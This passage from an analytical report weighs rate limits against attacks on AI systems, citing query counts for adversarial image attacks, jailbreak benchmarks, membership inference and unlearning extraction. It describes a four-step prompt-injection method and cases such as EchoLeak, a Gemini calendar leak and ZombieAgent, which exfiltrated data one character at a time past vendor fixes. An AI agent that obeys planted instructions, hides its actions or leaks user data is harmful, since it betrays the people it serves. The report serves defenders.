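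In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) compared three generations of a related attack that paints over a small part of the picture. Their method adds thin rectangles that look like scratches, then moves them one at a time to lower the correct label's score. The table gives untargeted success rates and average queries on 500 pictures, with about 1% of each picture painted over and a limit of 10,000 queries.

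| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS (2022) | 88.2%; 1,990 | 92.4%; 1,562 | 86.2%; 2,175 |
| IMPACT (2025) | 90.0%; 1,518 | 94.6%; 1,310 | 88.4%; 1,652 |
| STROKE (2026) | 92.8%; 1,469 | 100%; 231 | 95.8%; 1,106 |

The averages count each failed attack as 10,000 queries. Counting only successful attacks, STROKE averaged about 800 queries on ResNet-50. STROKE's advantage over IMPACT is uncertain. With 2% of the picture painted over, STROKE took 796 queries on ResNet-50 and IMPACT took 1,044 in the main comparison, but IMPACT took 839 in a matched rerun.

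On ViT-B/16, halving the query budget from 10,000 to 5,000 barely reduced STROKE's untargeted success rate, from 95.8% to 95.2%, but cut its targeted success rate from 69.6% to 43.2%. A query cap in this range therefore does little against an attacker who will accept any wrong label, but it helps considerably against one who needs a particular label.

All these counts are per picture. An attacker who wants to get 100 pictures past a filter at 1,000 queries each needs 100,000 queries.

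### Preparing the attack on another model

To prepare a transfer attack on an image classifier, the attacker computes the gradient from a surrogate model's parameters and alters the picture until the surrogate misclassifies it. The attacker sends no queries to the target until the picture is finished.

Transfer works because models trained on similar data for similar tasks tend to rely on the same features of a picture. Their decision boundaries are therefore similar, so an alteration that crosses one often crosses the other. Transfer works much better for untargeted attacks, because two models may both misclassify a picture but give it different wrong labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known transfer method that fooled some models up to 87.9% of the time when any wrong label would do, but only about 20% of the time at best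 when the label had to be a particular one.

In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) measured how much the similarity between the surrogate and the target model matters, using a simulated shop with an AI assistant. The assistant stores pictures that users upload and retrieves relevant ones before it recommends products. It finds them with an encoder, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that software can compare. The attacker uploads a picture altered so that the encoder will match it to certain later requests, which steers the assistant towards the attacker's products. When the surrogate, the encoder used to design the altered picture, was the same as the shop's, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. When the shop used a different but similarly trained encoder, the success rate was 68.8%, about 12 percentage points lower. With DINOv2, an encoder trained very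 differently, it was about 30 points lower.

Qian also changed the language model that reads the retrieved pictures and makes the recommendation. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time with GPT-4V, 76.8% with Qwen-VL-Max and 74.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 82.3% for an openly available Llama model. This is rather weak evidence that attacks transfer to closed multimodal models, because the attacker's surrogates included the encoder that the shop used, so the alterations didn't have to fool an unknown vision system. The closed models are also two to three years old.

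In the same study, an attack prepared on several surrogates succeeded 71.3% of the time with no queries to the target, while a score-based search succeeded 58.3% of the time with 1,000 queries. No query-based attack exceeded 64.7%, even with up to 10,000 queries. The zero-query attack took about two minutes to prepare, and the 1,000-query search took 45 minutes. A strict query cap would have stopped the search but not the zero-query attack. However, Qian measured the zero-query result under a separate protocol, so the 13-point difference is only a rough guide.

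### A surrogate and a few checks

An attacker can also use a few queries to improve a transfer attack. Cai and colleagues used 20 surrogates and weighted each one's influence on the alteration. The first query tests a picture made with equal weights. If that picture doesn't fool the target, the attack makes two new versions, one with a surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered, sends both to the target, and keeps the better one. It then repeats this with the next surrogate.

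In this search, the attacker adjusts 20 numbers instead of 150,528. Almost any choice of weights produces a picture that fools most of the surrogates, so the attacker starts close to success. On three standard image classifiers, the method achieved more than 90% targeted success with about three queries per picture, at least 30 times fewer than the best earlier methods. For untargeted attacks, success exceeded 99% with one or two queries. When the target returned only labels, the alterations still achieved over 90% targeted success in fewer than three queries.

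The surrogates and targets were all public models trained on the same pictures (ImageNet), which makes transfer easier. But Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose model they could not inspect, and changed its answer for 91% of pictures with an average of 2.9 queries. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% with two queries per picture on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Both results are several years old, and the services have probably changed since. Still, a limit of one query a minute would have delayed these attacks by only two or three minutes per picture.

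### Why published counts can be too low

Most researchers measure query counts on models that run on their own computers. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) concluded that black-box attacks are less effective against cloud services than studies of local models suggest. In a longer 2022 paper, they traced the difference to three common mistakes.

- Many attacks add their alterations to the raw picture and hand it straight to the model. Cloud services such as Google Cloud Vision receive encoded files, often JPEGs, and JPEG compression can remove part of a fine alteration.
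- Some attacks alter the picture after it has been shrunk to the model's input size. An outside attacker may not know this size and has to alter the larger original, which gives them more pixels to search. Shrinking also skips some pixels entirely, so changes to them have no effect.
- At least one attack, called Bandits, tests pictures with pixel values below 0 or above 255. A real service doesn't accept them.

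Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures, with at most 1,000 queries for each. Square Attack succeeded less often through a cloud service than on a local model and needed more queries, and Bandits did much worse. A simpler attack succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting. The researchers built the cloud service themselves around three standard classifiers, so the results show how encoding and resizing affect an attack but don't give a success rate against Google's or Amazon's models.

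Some of this criticism applies to newer results too. STROKE appears to add its rectangles after resizing, and in the 1% setting they are only one pixel wide, so they might not survive a real upload. The criticism applies less to the transfer attacks on commercial services, because those images still fooled the services after going through their processing.

Wu and colleagues also point out that search attacks are slow. A cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, so 1,000 queries sent one after another take 8 to 33 minutes. But attackers can send queries in parallel. Twenty simultaneous queries to Google Cloud Vision took 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for one. On the researchers' own service, attacking several pictures at once cut the total time by a factor of about five, with little change in the number of queries. A rate limit can prevent this speed-up.

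### Whether anyone attacks this way

Eykholt and colleagues doubt that many published attacks are practical. They examine one in which a hospital employee hides an improper look at a patient's record by making other requests that confuse an anomaly detector. The attacker has full access to the detector, which doctors and nurses would be unlikely to get. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows roughly 24,700 of a week's record requests, while they estimate that a doctor would see about 140.

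A study of a commercial phishing-page detector found a few pages that had been altered to evade it. The evaders had used blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none of the pages involved a published adversarial attack. This makes elaborate searches look less likely, but it gives little reassurance about rate limits, since such tricks need few queries or none. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) tested changes such as added noise, rotation and removal of colour on four commercial services. The changes fooled three of the services nearly every time, and Amazon's about half the time.

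Zero-query transfer also requires a suitable surrogate model. An attacker can download one for common image tasks, but may have to train one on the target's outputs if the system is specialised, as researchers did with Kaspersky's malware scanner. In another of MITRE's cases, researchers found that the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in message headers. They sent many emails and trained a surrogate on the scores they collected. A limit on email volume could have slowed that collection.

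Eykholt and colleagues argue that the long search before an attack gives defenders their best chance, because its near-identical queries are easy to notice. But they accept that a defender needs a robust model if the attacker already has an adversarial example.

### OWASP's estimates against the measurements

The table compares OWASP's estimates of the queries needed with measured averages per picture.

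| Attack | OWASP's estimate | Measured | Delay at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without knowledge of the model | thousands | 63, on tiny pictures (Eykholt and colleagues) | about 1 hour |
| Search with full knowledge | about a tenth of that | 7, on tiny pictures (Eykholt and colleagues) | 7 minutes |
| Small painted areas, any wrong label | tens, for patches | 176 to 1,469 (Gupta and colleagues) | 3 to 24 hours |
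| Small painted areas, one particular label | tens, for patches | 3,138 to 8,183 (Gupta and colleagues) | 2 to 6 days |
| Transfer from surrogates | 0 | 0, with 71.3% success (Qian) | none |
| Surrogates and a few checks | none given | about 3 (Cai and colleagues) | 3 minutes |

OWASP's "thousands" is reasonable for an attacker who starts from nothing and needs a particular label. It is probably too high for an untargeted search with scores, even allowing for the flaws that Wu and colleagues found. The tenfold saving from full knowledge matches the drop from 63 to 7 queries against the ordinary classifier, though the saving was closer to threefold against the resistant one. This saving hardly matters in practice, because an attacker with full knowledge can search on a private copy of the model.

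The measured query counts for patches are well above OWASP's figure, but the two may count different things. Gupta and colleagues searched from scratch for every picture. Some patches work on many pictures, so an attacker can design one on a surrogate model and query the target only to check it.

A defender who calculates a delay for an image classifier should therefore first find out whether a similar model is publicly available. If one is, N should be about three for each picture, and the rate limit adds almost no protection. If none is available and the service returns only labels, an N in the thousands is easier to justify, but the defender should also test how the classifier handles blurred, cropped and rotated pictures, since an attacker needs only one query to try each one.

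## How many requests it takes to misuse a language model or agent

Jailbreaking a language model takes at least one request, so the rate limit applies to the attacker, though it seldom delays them much. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text for another person's assistant to read and may never send that assistant a request.

### Comparing jailbreaks at equal budgets

A claim that a jailbreak works 90% of the time means little without the number of tries behind it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 published attacks and allowed each the same number of calls to the target model. Their measure is ASR@B, the attack success rate at budget B. For n harmful requests, it is

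ASR@B = (s_1(B) + s_2(B) + … + s_n(B)) / n,

where s_i(B) is 1 if a judge finds that at least one of the first B answers fulfils the purpose of harmful request i, and 0 otherwise. Every answer counts as a call, including refusals and blocked answers, and the attack on a request stops at its first success. The average number of calls counts a request that never succeeds as B calls.

Suppose a tester tries an attack on four requests, with up to 20 calls for each. The attack succeeds on call 1 for the first request, call 3 for the second, call 12 for the third, and never for the fourth. ASR@1 is then 25%, ASR@5 is 50% and ASR@20 is 75%. The average is (1 + 3 + 12 + 20) / 4 = 9 calls.

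The main comparison used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and allowed most attacks up to 100 calls. The targets were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, judged the answers.

The ranking of the attacks changed with the number of calls allowed. On the smaller Llama model, the TAP attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for the Best-of-N attack. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The gap at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, so some of it may be chance, but the gap at 5 calls is large.

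The attack that needed the fewest calls, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests and averaged 3.9 calls across the five models. At one query a minute, that is about four minutes per request. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who see only the model's answers need about a thousand queries, but they used other attacks, models and success criteria. A defender who needs a value of N for jailbreaks should take it from the most efficient known attack, so a thousand is far too high.

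He and colleagues also ran the attacks on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests. The table shows average success rates over the same five models. The last column shows what share of the successes within 100 calls would be prevented by a cap of 10 calls.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls | Prevented by a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 7% |
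| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 71.6% | 37% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 78.6% | 51% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 54.4% | 32% |

An attacker who knows about the cap can switch from Best-of-N to ReNeLLM and lose very little, so a defender who had tested only Best-of-N would wrongly conclude that the cap halves the risk. The cap in this table also applies to each forbidden request separately, which no operator can enforce because operators see only a stream of calls from an account. An attacker needs about four calls to one of these models for each forbidden answer, so getting a hundred answers takes about four hundred calls.

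ReNeLLM's low count excludes calls to the attacker's own language model. On the smaller Llama model, it passed 60% success with one call to the target per request, but it had also made an average of about 17 calls to the attacker's model, Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download and run on a good home computer. The target's rate limit doesn't slow this preparation, just as rate limits don't slow work on the surrogates that attackers use against image classifiers.

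### Newer models

He and colleagues also designed their own attack, ReCode, and tested it on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 20 calls. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests again, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. ReCode succeeded on 85% of requests for GPT-5 and 80% for Gemini, with an average of 7 to 8 calls. On Claude it succeeded on 46% and needed about twice as many calls.

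The next table shows the average success rate over the three models. For comparison, it also shows the rate predicted by the formula for B repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^B, where p is the success rate of the first call.

| Calls allowed | Measured success | Prediction if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 47% |
| 5 | 46.0% | 65% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 88% |
| 20 | 70.3% | 99% |

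Extra calls helped the attacker much less than the formula suggests. The easy requests succeed early, so later calls go to harder requests and more resistant models. For the same reason, a cap has to be very low to prevent much misuse. Limiting this attacker to 5 calls per request instead of 20 would prevent about a third of the successes.

Older attacks did much worse on these models. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, succeeded on 97% of the JailbreakBench requests against GPT-4o, but on 33% against GPT-5 and 11% against each of the other two. Some of the drop comes from the change of judge. On the two gpt-oss models, which both judges assessed, CodeAttack scored 89% and 82% with Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and 86% and 76% with GPT-4o as the judge. That difference of three to six points is too small to explain the fall from 97% to 33%, so the newer models probably resist these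 templates better.

He and colleagues did not simulate enforcement, so their success rates don't show how soon a provider would have closed the attacker's account. Their figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 allow an estimate. ReCode made 1,580 calls to that model, and a content filter blocked 40.4% of them, or about 638. With 46 successes, that is about 14 blocked calls per success. A simpler variant made 1,198 calls, of which the filter blocked 15.1%, and succeeded 57 times, or about three blocked calls per success. If the provider closed every account after ten blocked calls, ReCode would use up more than one account per success, while the simpler variant would get about three successes from each account. A limit on violations could therefore considerably increase the number of accounts this attack needs, but it wouldn't prevent the first few successes.

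The success rates may also overstate the harm. Automated judges decided what counted as a success, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone carry out a harmful plan. GPT-4o also rated how specific and convincing the answers were from 0 to 1, and the answers ReCode got from GPT-5 averaged 0.78, but an answer can score well on this scale and still be wrong. Some requests in public test sets ask for information that a web search would find. None of the models is a current flagship, and the experiments didn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

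### One search, many users

A jailbreak is a piece of text, so whoever finds one can pass it on. If the search took S queries and U people then use the result once each, the average is

S / U + 1

queries per person. With a search of 10,000 queries and a thousand users, that is 11 queries each. The cost is very uneven, however, because the finder sends 10,000 queries and everyone else sends one. At one query a minute, a rate limit delays the finder by a week, which may give the provider time to notice the search and change the model before the jailbreak spreads. It barely delays the others.

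A fixed jailbreak template can often succeed with one call per request. On the smaller Llama model, a single CodeAttack template did so on 62% of the HarmBench requests, a rate that neither PAIR nor Best-of-N reached within its first ten calls. The template's developers presumably tried many versions, but later users don't have to repeat that work. The developers may even have done the whole search on a surrogate model.

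Copied jailbreaks become less effective as models change. CodeAttack, for example, had an 11% success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At that rate, someone with a hundred forbidden requests would still get about eleven answers, using at most eight calls per request. A defender can measure this risk by running known jailbreaks against each new version of the service and recording how often they work on the first call.

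### How an attack can need no requests from the attacker

Prompt injection is most dangerous against agents, which are language models that can use tools, for instance to read email, open web pages or change files. In principle, the attack has four steps.

1. The attacker writes instructions into something that the victim's assistant may read later, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a web page.
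2. The victim asks the assistant an ordinary question.
3. The assistant gathers material to answer it, including the planted text, and passes everything to the model together with the question.
4. The model has no dependable way to tell which parts of this text are instructions and which are only material to read. If it treats the planted text as an instruction, it carries it out with the victim's access to files and tools.

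The victim sends the only query in this sequence, within their own quota. The attacker's N in the delay formula is zero, so T is zero at any rate limit. A total limit across all accounts doesn't help either, since the victim's question is legitimate traffic. Authentication also fails because, as OWASP points out, it confirms who an agent is, and an agent that has taken in planted instructions still passes the check.

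The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic explains in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that describes how the company tested the model) that one text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. How fast such an attack works depends on how often people's assistants visit the page.

### Documented cases

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files. They called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed it from Aim's account in *EchoLeak*. The attacker has no access to Copilot and sends the employee a single email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email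 along with other material and follows the instructions, putting confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the employee does have to use Copilot. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved sites from which the software could load content. Counting queries would not have revealed the attack, because the log would contain only one ordinary question from one employee.

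Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Researchers disclosed similar flaws in other assistants in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes one that Miggo Security found in Google's Gemini. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asks Gemini about their schedule, it writes a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gives the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the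 attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The other case shows how an attack can return after a fix. The security company Radware had found that a planted email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a Gmail inbox by adding it to a web address. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, but Radware found a way around this and called it ZombieAgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the new attack sent out the stolen text one character at a time, making a separate visit for each character to an address that the attacker had prepared. OpenAI fixed this version in mid-December 2025.

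A 20-character password would take about 20 such visits, all made by the victim's assistant during a single task. Limiting the assistant's page visits per task could therefore have slowed ZombieAgent, although limiting the attacker's queries could not. A limit on page visits would hardly have helped against EchoLeak, which needed only one outgoing request.

Researchers demonstrated these three cases, but a company has also used the technique. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and that it said it would stop. A defender therefore can't assume that text from a large, legitimate business is free of planted instructions.

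### Rehearsing an injection

An attacker who can't query the victim's assistant can often open an account with the same service and test attacks there, but those queries count towards a rate limit. OWASP estimates that attacks such as prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, but says attackers can often skip the trial and error by using ready-made inputs known to work.

A public competition gives some support to the estimate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no hint of it in its final answer. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or one in 31. The success rate ranged from 8.5% (one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5%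 (one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5. At one attempt a minute, 200 attempts take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

These rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker may need fewer attempts. But the participants could see the whole conversation before the planted text and knew exactly which action the agent was supposed to take, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted text.

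Successful attacks were often reusable. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker could practice on one service and attack another. Attacks may look more transferable than they are, because participants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on the next.

Attackers can also automate the rehearsal. *IterInject* (2026) describes a program that uses feedback from the agent to rewrite a planted text after each failure. It succeeded in 635 of 992 test cases on four models from Chinese developers. Successful attacks took three rounds on average, counting the original text as round one. The program succeeded in 237 of 248 cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after 1.6 rounds on average, and in 86 of 248 against GLM-5.1, after 6.2 rounds. A rate limit that allows a few dozen queries a day wouldn't interfere much with a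 rehearsal this short.

### First attempts and repeated attempts

Anthropic also reports how often planted texts succeed on the first attempt and within 15 attempts, where one attempt means that the agent reads one planted text. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, built the benchmark with government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were selected because they worked on many models. The last column again uses the formula for independent tries.

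| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result, but the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude. Anthropic tested its own models without their additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards.

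Cutting the attempts from 15 to 1 would prevent 85% to 90% of the successes in the table. A rate limit on the attacker can't do this, because the number of attempts depends on how many planted texts the agents read. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 people the same email, their assistants all read it, and it is about as effective as the attacks in the benchmark. On average, it would succeed against 2 assistants if they all run on Claude Opus 5, or 31 if they all run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Assistants are likely to respond similarly to identical emails, so a given email might fail everywhere or succeed in hundreds of cases. Limiting incoming email might reduce these numbers, but limiting queries to the model would not.

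A low average success rate can also hide a task that is much easier to attack. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, about 15 out of 2,800, but all of them were in one task, where the success rate was about one in 13. In 40 coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 tasks (4 when a classifier checked the incoming text). If the successes had fallen on the tasks at random, about 27 tasks would have had at least one. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because the attacker could practise on the same scenarios it was tested on. Still, a company that uses an agent for work like the vulnerable task would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

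The figures also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for Anthropic's leading model of November 2025 on an older Gray Swan benchmark: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its newer models do too well on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on a screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Five months later, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in one of the 14 screen-operating tasks, or 7%, although the two tests may not have been identical.

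Few comparable figures exist for other companies' models. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of tool, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A company that builds an agent on one of these models will probably have to measure that rate itself, with its own tools and the kind of documents its agent reads.

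## How many queries it takes to extract data or copy a model

Attackers may query a model to find out whether a patient's record was in the training data, recover something the developer has tried to remove, or build a copy of the model. The number of queries they need depends mostly on how much they have to learn, which ranges from a single bit to billions of numbers.

### Whether one record was in the training data

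In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, a "yes" reveals the patient's diagnosis. The attacker needs at most one bit of information, so a single query may be enough.

Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. But some examples are so easy that any model is confident about them, so applying one confidence threshold to every record produces many false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by comparing each record with its own baseline. Its likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps.

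1. The attacker trains many surrogate models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Each surrogate gives the record's correct label some confidence p. The attacker converts this to log(p / (1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to each half of the surrogates.
3. The attacker sends the record to the target and converts its confidence in the same way.
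4. The attacker divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the converted values average 6 with the record and 3 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target's confidence is 99.5%, the converted value is 5.3, which is about 11 times as likely if the developer trained on the record as it would be otherwise.

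A membership inference attack is useful only if it rarely mistakes other records for training records. Researchers therefore report the share of training records it identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a very small share of other records (the false-positive rate). The table shows LiRA's results on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images.

| Queries per picture | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 0.001% false positives |
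|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The extra queries are mirrored or slightly shifted versions of the picture. At the 0.1% level, the attack succeeds two thirds as often with one query as with 162, so a cap of one query per picture would prevent only a third of the successes. Most of the work is training the surrogates, which happens offline. The researchers trained 256 of them in roughly a day, at about six minutes each, and an attacker can reuse them for every record.

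LiRA needs confidence scores, but a service that returns only labels is also vulnerable to a one-query attack. Earlier label-only attacks measured how much they had to alter a picture before its label changed, which took up to about 6,000 queries, or 100 hours at one a minute. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) makes this measurement on surrogate models instead. It calculates an alteration just large enough to change the label if the picture was not in the training data, then sends the altered picture to the target once. If the label stays the same, the picture was probably in the training data. On CIFAR-10, up to 96.2% of the pictures that OSLO identified as training data really were, compared with 64.5% and 71.4% for two attacks that used about 6,000 queries. Each figure is the attack's best result while identifying more than 1% of the training pictures, so OSLO may miss most of them.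 The attacker also needs data similar to the target's training data.

### Why a "yes" is often wrong

Precision, the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct, depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. With LiRA's one-query true-positive rate of 5.6% and false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision is 98% if half the candidates were in the data, 86% if a tenth were, and 36% if one in a hundred was.

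Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that most tests assume the even split, although training records are usually a small minority of the population. Earlier tests also favoured the attacker by using overconfident models and by setting the threshold with the target's own training data, which an outsider seldom has. Without these advantages, LiRA's precision often fell from near-perfect to much lower, and the records it flagged changed considerably from one training run to the next. Ordinary measures against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples much better than new ones, weakened the attack without reducing the model's accuracy.

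OWASP puts the number of queries for membership inference at "1-many", depending on whether the attacker is checking one person or a long list. Suppose the list has 10,000 names and 100 of them were in the training data. At one query each, LiRA would flag about six of the 100 and ten people who were not in the data. At one query a minute, checking the whole list would take a week. A rate limit can therefore slow down an attacker who screens a whole population, but it doesn't protect a person the attacker has already picked out.

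### Weak results on large language models

Even a strong membership inference attack does little better than guessing against large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion parameters, to test an attack called LiRA. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. When the models had a typical amount of training data and saw each text once, LiRA's AUC never reached 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. For many texts, the attack's verdict was close to random and could change if the training texts came in a different order.

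The attack works better when a model has trained on the same data repeatedly. In one model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. This may partly explain why fine-tuned models leak more, since developers often train them several times on a small private dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that identified 66.3% of the training texts of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, with 1% false positives. An earlier attack identified 17.5%. The new attack does not require training surrogate models, only the public model from which the fine-tuning started.

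GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the figure may not apply to current models. Still, a company that fine-tunes a public model on customer records can't rely on the weak results for pre-trained models and should test its fine-tuned model.

### One private fact from ten noisy answers

Research on databases shows that well-chosen queries can reveal a fact the system tries to obscure. Diffix answers counting questions about a private dataset and adds random noise to protect individuals. An attacker who knows a person's age, nationality and other details can request counts for two groups that differ only by that person. Apart from the noise, the difference between the counts reveals an unknown fact about the person, such as a diagnosis.

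*QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) automated the search for such questions. For each person, the program tested up to 20,000 sets of queries on private copies of the system and sent only the best set to the real one. It guessed a yes/no fact correctly 69.3% of the time with 10 queries and 77.8% with 100, compared with 50% by chance. Cutting the cap from 100 queries to 10 would therefore leave the attacker with about 70% of the advantage over chance.

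### Finding what a model was made to forget

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove information from a trained language model for legal, privacy or safety reasons. Several unlearning methods train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject, but the refusals can reveal the subject. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant that refuses to discuss a certain patient in connection with HIV treatment. The unusual refusal reveals the connection, even if the model never confirms it.

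Their attack takes names and question forms from questions the model still answers, recombines them, and records which combinations the model refuses. It first tries a broad range of names, then returns more often to those that have drawn refusals. The table compares this search with others on two benchmarks. The hidden target is a single name in TOFU and an ordered pair of names in PISTOL.

| Benchmark | Search | Queries | Runs that identified the forgotten item |
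|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | random | 5,000 | 18.5% |
| TOFU | standard adaptive method | 5,000 | 87.5% |
| TOFU | targeted | 5,000 | 100% |
| PISTOL | random | 1,000 | 29.6% |
| PISTOL | every combination | 18,216 | 88.9% |
| PISTOL | targeted | 1,000 | 100% |

On PISTOL, the targeted search did better than a complete sweep that used 18 times as many queries. The models also refused questions about related pairs of names, and the sweep could not always distinguish these from the pair the model had been made to forget. On TOFU, even the random search queried the right name in every run, but it rarely gathered enough evidence to identify it.

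Au and colleagues emphasise that the targeted search used 5,000 queries, only 0.6% of TOFU's 804,138 possible queries (223 names times 3,606 question forms). That percentage exaggerates how much the search reduced the number of queries, because the attack had already merged the question forms into 74 and kept 30 of them before querying the model. This left 6,690 combinations, and 5,000 is about three quarters of that. However, the attack also worked with all 3,606 forms, succeeding in every run on two of the three model families and in 87.5% of runs on the other, so most of the reduction seems to be real.

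The attacker also needs to learn little, despite the large number of queries. Picking one name out of 223 takes 7.8 bits of information, or eight yes/no questions if each could rule out half the names. The attack needs far more queries because it tests one name at a time and some refusals are misleading. With a rule for stopping early, it took about 2,500 queries. That is 41 hours at one query a minute, but 30 seconds at the 5,000 a minute that OpenAI allows its lowest paid tier.

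On TOFU, the attack also recovered 87% of the forgotten questions, though 42% of the questions it listed were false positives. It doesn't recover the answers, and it needs a list of candidate names that includes the right one. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Recovering training text word for word

Reproducing a text takes far more information than recognising it, but the attacker doesn't have to supply that information if the model has memorised the text. The number of queries needed then depends on the probability p that a single try produces the text.

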